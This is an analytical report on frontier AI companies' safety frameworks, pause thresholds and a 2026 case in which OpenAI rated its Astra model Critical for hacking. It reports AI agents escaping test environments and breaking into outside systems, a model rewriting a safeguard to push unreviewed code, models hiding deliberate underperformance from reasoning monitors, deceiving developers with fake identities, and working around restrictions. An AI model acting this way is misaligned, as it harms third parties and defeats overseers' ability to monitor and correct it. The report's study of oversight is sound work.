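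The company could agree in writing with external evaluators on what its staff may share, who may share it, and who settles doubtful cases. Employees would then know the limits before they spoke, and a company that fired someone for crossing them could show its board the rule. When the evaluator is investigating the company's mistakes, a board committee should settle doubtful cases, because managers who might be at fault should not decide what the evaluator can see.

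## What would trigger a pause, and who decides?

A warning from an employee or a red team carries more weight if the company has already said what would make it stop. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic all have frameworks that address this, and OpenAI's has the clearest requirement to halt development. The others mostly promise to continue only while the company considers the risk acceptable. In every case, the company itself decides whether a model has exceeded the limit.

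### The clauses compared

The table compares five companies' promises about models still in development, as stated in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), and version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP.

| Company and date | A capability that counts | What the company promises | Main way out | Who decides |
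|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards | OpenAI writes the standard for those safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Continue only with adequate security | Security may count as adequate if it matches that of similar models | An unnamed "governance function" approves releases |
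| Meta, April 2026 | Contributing substantially to a catastrophe while still in development | Continue only if the risk is acceptable | Meta need protect the weights only as far as is "commercially practicable" | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| xAI, June 2026 | No stated level | Continue only if the risk is acceptable | xAI gives no measure of what is acceptable | Nobody named |
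| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replacing its research staff or doubling the pace of AI progress | Delay in two situations that depend on its competitors | Anthropic needs strong evidence about those competitors | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

OpenAI reserves its Critical level for abilities that would create a new kind of threat. Besides hacking, these include helping an expert create a dangerous new biological agent and fully automating AI research. OpenAI writes the standard that ends a halt, so it could shorten or avoid a halt by finishing that document. It has also promised that a Critical model will have sufficient safeguards during development, so the document alone should not be enough, but OpenAI also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

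At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, which is a real check if the board hears about the problem in time.

Google DeepMind never says outright that it would stop. It requires protections against misuse only before it releases a model to outsiders. Google could therefore keep training a model that gives serious help with biological weapons, without the filters a public version would need, as long as it guarded the weights. Google argues that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. That leaves theft as the main danger, and Google can settle for less security than it recommends if other companies with similar models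 do no better. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several of the latest changes but calls the new one-paragraph section on governance thin.

Meta calls its response to a Critical model "Develop with Mitigations", but this might amount to a halt, because Meta says the security such a model needs would leave too few people with access for active development to continue. Meta promises to resume only once its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The exception for security that isn't commercially practicable is more worrying, because a company could skip measures it finds too expensive, and nobody can take back stolen weights.

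xAI's promise is the weakest. Even if leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, xAI says only that it "may" shut the system down for a time.

OpenAI and Google also let rivals' behaviour affect their own standards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another company has released an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google may treat a rival's weak protections as a sign that its own release adds little risk. It does not promise to announce this, and its security need only match the rival's. If every company followed Google's rule, the most careless one could set the standard for all of them.

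### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and reasons.

In their ideal framework, a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability of a given amount of harm. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a matching, measurable standard of protection. If a model shows the sign and the company cannot meet the standard, the company pauses. For example, a company might accept a one-in-a-million chance each year that its model kills a thousand people. If it later changed this to one in a thousand, everyone could see that it had loosened the rule. All twelve companies scored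 below 25% on defining the risk they would accept.

The top four companies scored 50% on halting development, and most of the rest scored 25% or less. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause, and it was often unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision. Overall, Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the industry's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

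The shortfall was largest in governance, where the median company scored 20% and a company combining the best practices would have scored 75%. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. It is encouraging that the largest shortfall was in governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer or name a decision-maker without waiting for a scientific advance.

The researchers checked whether companies had made a commitment, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement. A low score for halting means the written promise is vague or missing. The company might still stop in practice, but outsiders have little reason to count on it.

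The grades are also out of date for most of the companies in the table. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published new versions of their policies since the study, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of OpenAI's document dated from 2023, when models were far below its Critical thresholds. METR's 2025 count of companies with conditions for halting development is also out of date, because it used the version of Anthropic's policy that still included the promise to pause.

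Some of the new versions are better in places. Google DeepMind added lower warning levels for certain dangers and recommended stronger security for models that could help with weapons or hacking. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called its new framework significantly more rigorous, and the framework is fairly specific about who makes decisions.

xAI's framework became vaguer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) recorded two numerical limits in an earlier version. xAI's models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI (2025) still promised quantitative thresholds in the version dated 31 December, but the June 2026 version contains none. The honesty limit was extremely lenient, since a model could lie almost half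 the time and pass. Yet outsiders could at least run MASK themselves, whereas nobody can test whether a risk is "acceptable" to xAI.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute raised Meta from sixth to fourth in its safety ranking and lowered xAI from fourth to seventh, though the ranking covers much more than frameworks.

### A threshold that keeps changing

Companies choose vague clauses, but precise ones are hard to write. Anthropic, for example, has revised its threshold for automated AI research four times since adding it in October 2024. The threshold matters because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on all the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them.

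| Version of the RSP | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating an entry-level, remote researcher's work, and dramatically speeding up the growth of effective compute |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but Anthropic made clear that overall AI progress must double, not researchers' productivity |
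| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of progress in a way that automation plausibly explains and that seems likely to lead to further acceleration |

Most of these changes dealt with a real problem. A good programming tool might "significantly advance" AI development without being dangerous. An entry-level researcher is easier to picture, but a model might do nine-tenths of the job and fail at the rest, so people could disagree about whether it had "fully" automated the work. The clarification in April mattered because researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the pace of progress, for example if they still had to wait for computing power.

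The old policy required Anthropic, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February revision also removed that duty. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept only the higher of its two earlier thresholds. At that threshold, it now recommends that the whole industry make a similar argument, but it doesn't promise to make one itself.

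### What doubling the pace means

Anthropic explains the doubling rule with an example. In a normal year, a company might use three times as much computing power and make its methods three times as efficient, which gives a ninefold increase in effective compute. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. This requires roughly an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), because the yearly increases multiply.

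The rule is more demanding than it sounds if AI improves methods faster than it can add computing power, which depends on building chips and data centres. If computing power still grew threefold, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81. AI would have to produce three normal years of better methods (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

The July version uses two baselines. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best pace seen without such help over at least three generations of models. If that best pace was 12-fold a year, twice that pace would be 12 × 12, or 144-fold a year.

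Anthropic also decided what to do if AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose computing power becomes scarce and good ideas harder to find, so that effective compute would grow only threefold a year without AI's help, but AI tools keep growth at ninefold. Ninefold growth fits two years of threefold growth into one, so AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it, even though progress is no faster than before.

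Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, in which better AI keeps speeding up the development of even better AI. If progress is steady, AI's help might continue to offset the slowdown from other causes, so there may be no reason to expect acceleration.

This forecast is reasonable as long as both trends continue. But if the shortage of computing power ended, AI's contribution would remain and progress could speed up suddenly. Even while the pace was steady, Anthropic would rely heavily on AI in its research, which would give a model many chances to sabotage the work. Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage covers some of this danger, and a model that could replace the entire research staff would count whatever the pace of progress.

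Other companies set different thresholds. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows about 1.7-fold in three months at the normal pace, and would grow about 16-fold at five times that pace. Two companies with identical models could therefore honestly disagree about whether AI research was moving dangerously fast.

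### Where the measurements fail

Even a clear threshold is useful only if testers can tell when a model has crossed it. To do that, they first have to draw out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that some tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and best-of-N sampling, which gives it several attempts and keeps the best. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A tester who tried only once would probably miss an ability that a persistent criminal would be likely to find.

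Anthropic's first policy called for using 1% of compute for elicitation. Version 2.0 instead called for testers to match the effort that attackers would probably make. This is a better goal, but compliance is harder to check because an auditor could verify the 1% from company records but would have to guess the likely effort of future attackers.

OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of models. It tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, so testers don't mistake a refusal for an inability. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans either to work around this or to use a cautious upper estimate of its ability. This precaution is necessary because GPT-6 Astra quietly held back on some safety research tasks.

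For AI research, Google DeepMind may also use its own experience of how much its models speed up the work. It argues that no outsider is likely to try harder than Google to automate AI research. This is sensible and avoids the problem of designing a realistic test, but only Google can see the evidence.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, only a harder test can show how much more it can do. Anthropic's quick biology tests reached this point before the company had determined how dangerous its models were.

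Replacing old tests creates a different problem, because a company that can change its tests freely can choose ones its model will pass. If it can't change them, though, the tests will soon show nothing. Anthropic's 2024 review describes replacing the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests, although one reading of its policy required it to amend the policy first. The new tests were probably better. Later that year, Anthropic stopped committing to specific tests in advance, and Meta has no fixed set either.

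Sometimes a company decides that it set a threshold too low. Anthropic originally planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify stronger safeguards and would only trigger more testing.

When tests no longer give clear results, people have to use their judgement. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its RSP.

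Anthropic probably did not change the rule to protect one model, since it had been discussing a new policy for more than a year, although the timing looks bad. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report gave the public some of the analysis the threshold would have required, but Anthropic did not have to decide whether the model had crossed it. Even so, Anthropic dropped its nearest threshold just as it was losing the ability to tell whether its models had crossed it.

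### The incentive not to declare

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, a company can choose the answer it prefers, and it will strongly prefer "no" if a halt would be expensive. Suppose a halt would cost the company $1 billion and cost nobody else anything. If the model has crossed the threshold, continuing would cause $10 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers.

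Now suppose the evidence suggests a 30% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The expected damage is $3 billion, three times the cost of a halt, so society would be better off if the company stopped. But the company's expected loss from continuing is only $600 million, so it does better by carrying on. A halt would be in the company's interest only if the chance were above 50%, while society would benefit from one at anything above 10%.

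This can affect the result even if nobody lies. The manager in the earlier example, who repeats a test until the model fails, is an extreme case. More often, people might stop looking for better elicitation techniques once they have a reassuring answer, or demand stronger proof of danger than of safety. They can do this in good faith, and an outsider who reads the final report may not notice.

Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's justifications for rewriting its policy. Under the new policy, crossing the automated-research threshold has milder consequences. Anthropic would need an outside review if it heavily redacted its report on such a model, and it might have to delay if its competitors were careful or far behind. It can therefore be more candid about its models, but admitting that one has crossed the threshold also does less to protect people. Any company that writes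 its own thresholds faces this trade-off between honest reporting and a strong response.

Companies sometimes act against this incentive. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that it had to, and OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September 2026. Fear of embarrassment, pressure from employees and sincere concern about the danger can all outweigh the incentive. But outsiders know only about the thresholds that companies admit to crossing, so they cannot tell from these cases how often a company has kept quiet.

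### What could make thresholds more reliable

Companies can build in a buffer so that the warning comes before a model is dangerous. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold increase takes nearly ten months. A company with this buffer would therefore have to finish its safeguards, or stop, about ten months before the model became dangerous. That is a heavy burden in an industry that releases a major model every few months.

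A buffer also gives less warning when progress speeds up. At double the pace, effective compute would grow sixfold in five months and could grow ninefold in six months. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so a model could pass through the whole buffer unnoticed between two reports unless Anthropic tested it in the meantime.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because it could not predict with confidence how large the margin should be. Google DeepMind still sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels and may adjust them if progress speeds up. It may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it thinks the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Moving the threshold is reasonable after a false alarm, but Google DeepMind could also do it to dismiss a valid warning.

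Another remedy is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever the company cannot rule out that its model has crossed it. Anthropic did this with ASL-3, and in August 2026 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. The rule makes weak testing less attractive, because a poor test cannot clear a model. A company that wants to continue has to show that its model is safe.

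This rule produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are over the line. If the tests clear none of those 10 and only 70% of the 90 safe ones, the rule would apply to 37 models, 27 of them safe. If models became so capable that the tests could clear only 10% of the safe ones, it would apply to 91 models, 81 of them safe. Few companies would accept a halt with so many false alarms, so the rule works better with less disruptive precautions. Google DeepMind uses it for models that might evade human control, but the main consequence is a periodic risk assessment.

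Anthropic has promised a sabotage report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, which may offer a way around the problem. Establishing that one model is clearly stronger than another is usually easier than establishing that it can replace a researcher, so there is less to argue about. The company will write some unnecessary reports, but that is far less disruptive than halting unnecessarily.

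Outside judges could remove much of the incentive to keep quiet, because they would not lose money by declaring a threshold crossed. Anthropic favours such judges in principle, but for now its external reviewers only comment. These reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, which asks them to publish their views within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. OpenAI promises outside testing of a model's dangerous abilities only if it thinks a release warrants such testing and the testing is "available and feasible".

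A judge with real authority would need to see the company's most sensitive research, and few people have both the skill and the independence for the job. Time is also short, since a 30-day review would take up more than a quarter of the roughly 110 days between major models. Judges who lose nothing from a halt might also order one too readily, so the rules would have to set how much evidence a halt requires.

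As a smaller step, a company could immediately give the job of declaring a threshold crossed to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer helps set a model's risk level and can also approve its release. At OpenAI, the board committee could appoint the Safety Advisory Group instead of leaving this to the chief executive, and the group could send its finding to the committee before the chief executive decides what to do. The chief executive could still go ahead, but would know that the committee had seen the warning.

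## Does a company stop when the threshold is reached?

In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its work on a new model, Astra, because it might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a frontier AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over that danger. OpenAI continued other work on Astra during the pause and released the model less than a month later.

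### From the break-in to the release

In July, some of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which jobs could resume.

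OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from the scores it gets. The company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

Astra had no part in the break-in. But on the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model, and it said so publicly the next day. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

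On 18 August the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many smaller jobs. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and formally classed Astra as Critical on 1 September. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

| What OpenAI paused | When the pause began | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools | Right after the break-in | Job by job |
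| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | After the break-in | After two weeks |
| Work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules | 7 August | Job by job, with many still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future version of Astra | Some time before 18 August | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | OpenAI gave no date | Still on hold on 1 September |

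OpenAI said it restarted the large run once its new safety and security requirements were in place. It had promised on 18 August to gather more evidence from smaller runs first, but its announcement of the restart gave no results from them. The public therefore doesn't know what OpenAI had learned that made it safe to end the longest pause.

The new monitoring includes a small pause rule. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is better designed than most pause commitments because it sets a deadline and calls for a pause when staff are unsure. But it is slow, because OpenAI also allows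 up to 30 minutes for the alert itself, and an AI agent can do a lot in an hour.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to find previously unknown flaws in the browser and combine them into a working attack. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

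An outside security laboratory, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. One version of OpenAI's threshold requires a model to break into "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Astra had succeeded twice in OpenAI's own tests and failed in Irregular's, so OpenAI could have argued that it fell short of the threshold.

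OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which counts in its favour. But it did so on 1 September, after it had restarted the large run and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Rating the model Critical was therefore much less disruptive than it would have been in early August, because OpenAI no longer had to stop anything.

### The evidence for releasing it

OpenAI's case for release depended partly on stopping criminals from using Astra. Ordinary users got a version that completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, while vetted defenders got one that completed 92%. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

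The other part of the case was that Astra would not start an attack by itself. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target nearby, which the models had no permission to attack. This setup resembled the situation that led to the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in about 55% of attempts, and Astra never did.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked for emergency changes from an unreviewed version of the code. Astra rewrote the safeguard that blocked such changes and tried to go ahead.

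These results are encouraging, but Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Astra has much more control over what it writes. In one test, OpenAI told models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time but Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

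A model that can hide its abilities can also avoid triggering a pause, which is a serious problem for any policy based on thresholds. OpenAI had to instruct Astra to hide its abilities in this test, and it released the model because other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They relied on an internal report, of which the public has a summary.

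### What outside reviewers said

The UK government's AISI put Astra in simulated hacking tests that appeared to have internet access by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive software developers and making useful contributions to a project to win their trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 attempts.

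AISI could not tell how well this predicted real behaviour, because Astra often suspected that the environment was fake. However, a news report carried by Rep. Ted Lieu's office described AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code.

AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged safety research. It found that Astra's abilities could help it evade monitoring, but AISI ran out of time to test whether Astra would succeed while working as an agent.

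Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of attempts, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo therefore thought the low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence of whether Astra was safe.

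OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these doubts alongside its own results. But its summary of the two reviews doesn't include either group's verdict on whether to release the model, and neither group had the power to stop the release. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its own section on alignment that not having observed failures did not establish that Astra was reliable.

### Did the framework cause the pause?

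The timing suggests that the break-in caused the first part of the pause. OpenAI dates the two weeks without reinforcement learning from the Hugging Face incident, and in its account the first new controls came before the finding about Astra. In the week of that finding, a member of its technical staff told a security conference that OpenAI was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

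The scope of the new rules also suggests that OpenAI adopted them because of the break-in. They require the new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI had rated Sol only High for hacking, so the Critical threshold can't be the reason Sol needed the same monitoring.

The Preparedness Framework better explains what OpenAI did from 7 August. The company announced its finding within a day, named the threshold, and applied the strictest security rules to Astra because of it. A company without a threshold could have treated the test results as good news about its next product. The framework also gave safety staff an agreed reason to delay work that others wanted to finish.

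According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that the changes were part of a general tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the break-in. That is probably true of the later changes, but harder to believe of the first ones, which OpenAI made immediately after the break-in.

Other pressures may have mattered too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed four senior people who had recently left, including the heads of ethics and safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and thought more researchers would have left without it. The Trump administration was also working out how to review models before release. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of these pressures mattered, but the break-in was more persuasive to the company's staff than any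 written threshold could be, because it had shown them what an escaped AI agent could do.

### Was a partial pause what the policy required?

Read literally, OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Yet on 18 August some training and testing of Astra continued under the new security rules.

OpenAI can defend this in two ways. First, it can argue that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical. When a model only looks likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI's framework requires it to start work on safeguards, and these were ready by the time of the formal finding. Second, it can argue that the security controls it listed on 7 August were the specification, so any duty to halt that began that day also ended that day.

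Both defences are plausible, but they leave the halt clause with almost no effect. The first lets a company keep developing a model by postponing the formal finding until its safeguards are finished, and the second lets it end a halt by writing a list. The Astra case supports a complaint that a critic made when OpenAI adopted this version of the framework in 2025. The critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure the company had to be that they worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

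OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it did not. Its announcement of Astra's rating linked to the 2025 version. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, the company was still working on new rules for training runs. It said publicly that the safeguards had to keep criminals from using Astra's most dangerous skills, and quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself, but it did not publish a pass mark for either requirement.

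A complete halt might not have been wiser, because OpenAI needed to run Astra to learn how dangerous it was and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI also moved safety research to the more secure systems first. A better rule would stop everything except this kind of work, which could continue only in secure conditions. It would also specify what evidence is needed to end the halt.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If this had been a binding rule in August, OpenAI would have needed such documentation to restart its largest run.

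### What the pause cost

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, about a quarter of the usual gap of roughly 110 days between major models. The true delay could be longer or shorter, because OpenAI had not announced a release date and would have spent some of that time on tests anyway.

The monitoring slows work for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With the same computing power, the company can therefore do one-sixth less monitored work, and a job that used all the available power for 30 days would now take 36. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a 20% overhead on computing, but the figure applies only to running the models that OpenAI monitors. OpenAI also mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research"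 from the new security rules, but gave no figures.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not join the slowdown. On 14 August, it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, after Anthropic accidentally gave them internet access. Anthropic had described this situation, in which one company slows down while another carries on, when it dropped its promise to pause.

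OpenAI does not seem to have lost much. Patience (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on most of the comparisons OpenAI published at launch. OpenAI chose those comparisons, so they may favor its model, but the company was clearly still near the front.

This is a modest counterexample to the view that no company can realistically pause alone, since a leading company could apparently stop some of its training for a few weeks. But Anthropic's argument was mainly about longer pauses, such as one that lasts until somebody invents a new safeguard. OpenAI mostly needed measures that engineers already knew how to carry out, such as isolating computers from the internet and encrypting copies of the model.

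Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. She argued that slowing down should mean giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. That makes sense, since a fixed wait can be too short or too long depending on how hard the problem is. But it also makes the standards more important, because a company that both sets them and judges whether it has met them can always decide that it has had enough time.

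### Anthropic's choice without a promise

Anthropic had already held back a model for similar reasons. In April 2026, at most about two months after dropping its promise to pause, it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability.

Anthropic's safety framework did not obviously require this. The thresholds in its current policy cover weapons, sabotage and automated research, not hacking as such. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" about the release.

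At least 40 days passed between the restriction of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, compared with 27 between OpenAI's warning and Astra's release. Anthropic, which had not promised to pause, therefore kept this level of hacking ability from the public for longer. But its decision was less demanding in one respect, because it restricted who could use the model and did not announce any halt to training. Restricting access reduces the danger from criminals with an account, but it does much less to prevent theft or a model escaping during a test, as had just happened at OpenAI.

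Promises may still make a difference. The companies had different models, safeguards and recent accidents, so we can't tell what Anthropic would have done with its old promise or OpenAI without its framework. The cases do show that a company can act cautiously when no rule forces it to, and that a company whose rule calls for a halt can do something less than halt.

These two cases are also too few to show what companies usually do. If companies held back dangerous models only half the time, there would still be a 25% chance that they did so in both of the first two cases. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because the companies announced both cases themselves, and a company that ignored a warning would have no reason to announce it.

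Hacking may also be the danger most likely to make a company stop. A model that can break into well-protected systems can break into its developer's own, and the company can test for this ability in days by having the model attack real software. A biological threat mostly endangers people outside the company, and tests of it take much longer. The most complete stop so far came in June, when Fable 5 was suspended for every user after a government order.

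### The next decision

OpenAI has already set itself another limit. After finding that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, it wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is safe. It did not say what the limit was. It could make this a real commitment by choosing one of its existing tests, publishing the lowest score it would accept, and promising not to release a model that scored lower.

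Stopping should at least be getting easier. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads", on its *Safety* news page. A company that runs thousands of jobs at once needs a tool like this to halt them quickly.

Automated AI research would test OpenAI's willingness to halt development. Astra was below even the High level for this ability, so the company has not yet faced that decision. A model at the Critical level would do much of the work of improving its successors. Halting that model's development could deprive OpenAI of its fastest source of progress, and a rival with a similar model would gain far more from a month's lead than Anthropic could have gained in August.

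## Can outsiders check, and is there a penalty?

The public will learn that a model has passed OpenAI's unstated limit on monitoring only if OpenAI announces it. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to tell people about things their models had done.

### What companies disclose unprompted

Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and the websites of US government agencies, according to Turner, Scorah and Koch. These attacks came to light in September. Members of Congress complained that OpenAI was refusing to answer their questions about other incidents. Altman admitted the delay but did not explain it.

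Some warning signs were in OpenAI's own emails. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in.

Anthropic disclosed more on its own initiative, but its first search was incomplete. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been operating on the false assumption that they were in a simulation, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. The agents missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for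 METR, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The fourth incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months. It came to light because METR, an outsider, was about to look at the records, so METR was useful without having to find the incident itself.

Anthropic announced more cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In one, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic said that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and that the impact was minimal. It suspended live internet access for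 all its internal evaluations. That is a sensible response to the model's behaviour, but it does not address the delay in noticing it.

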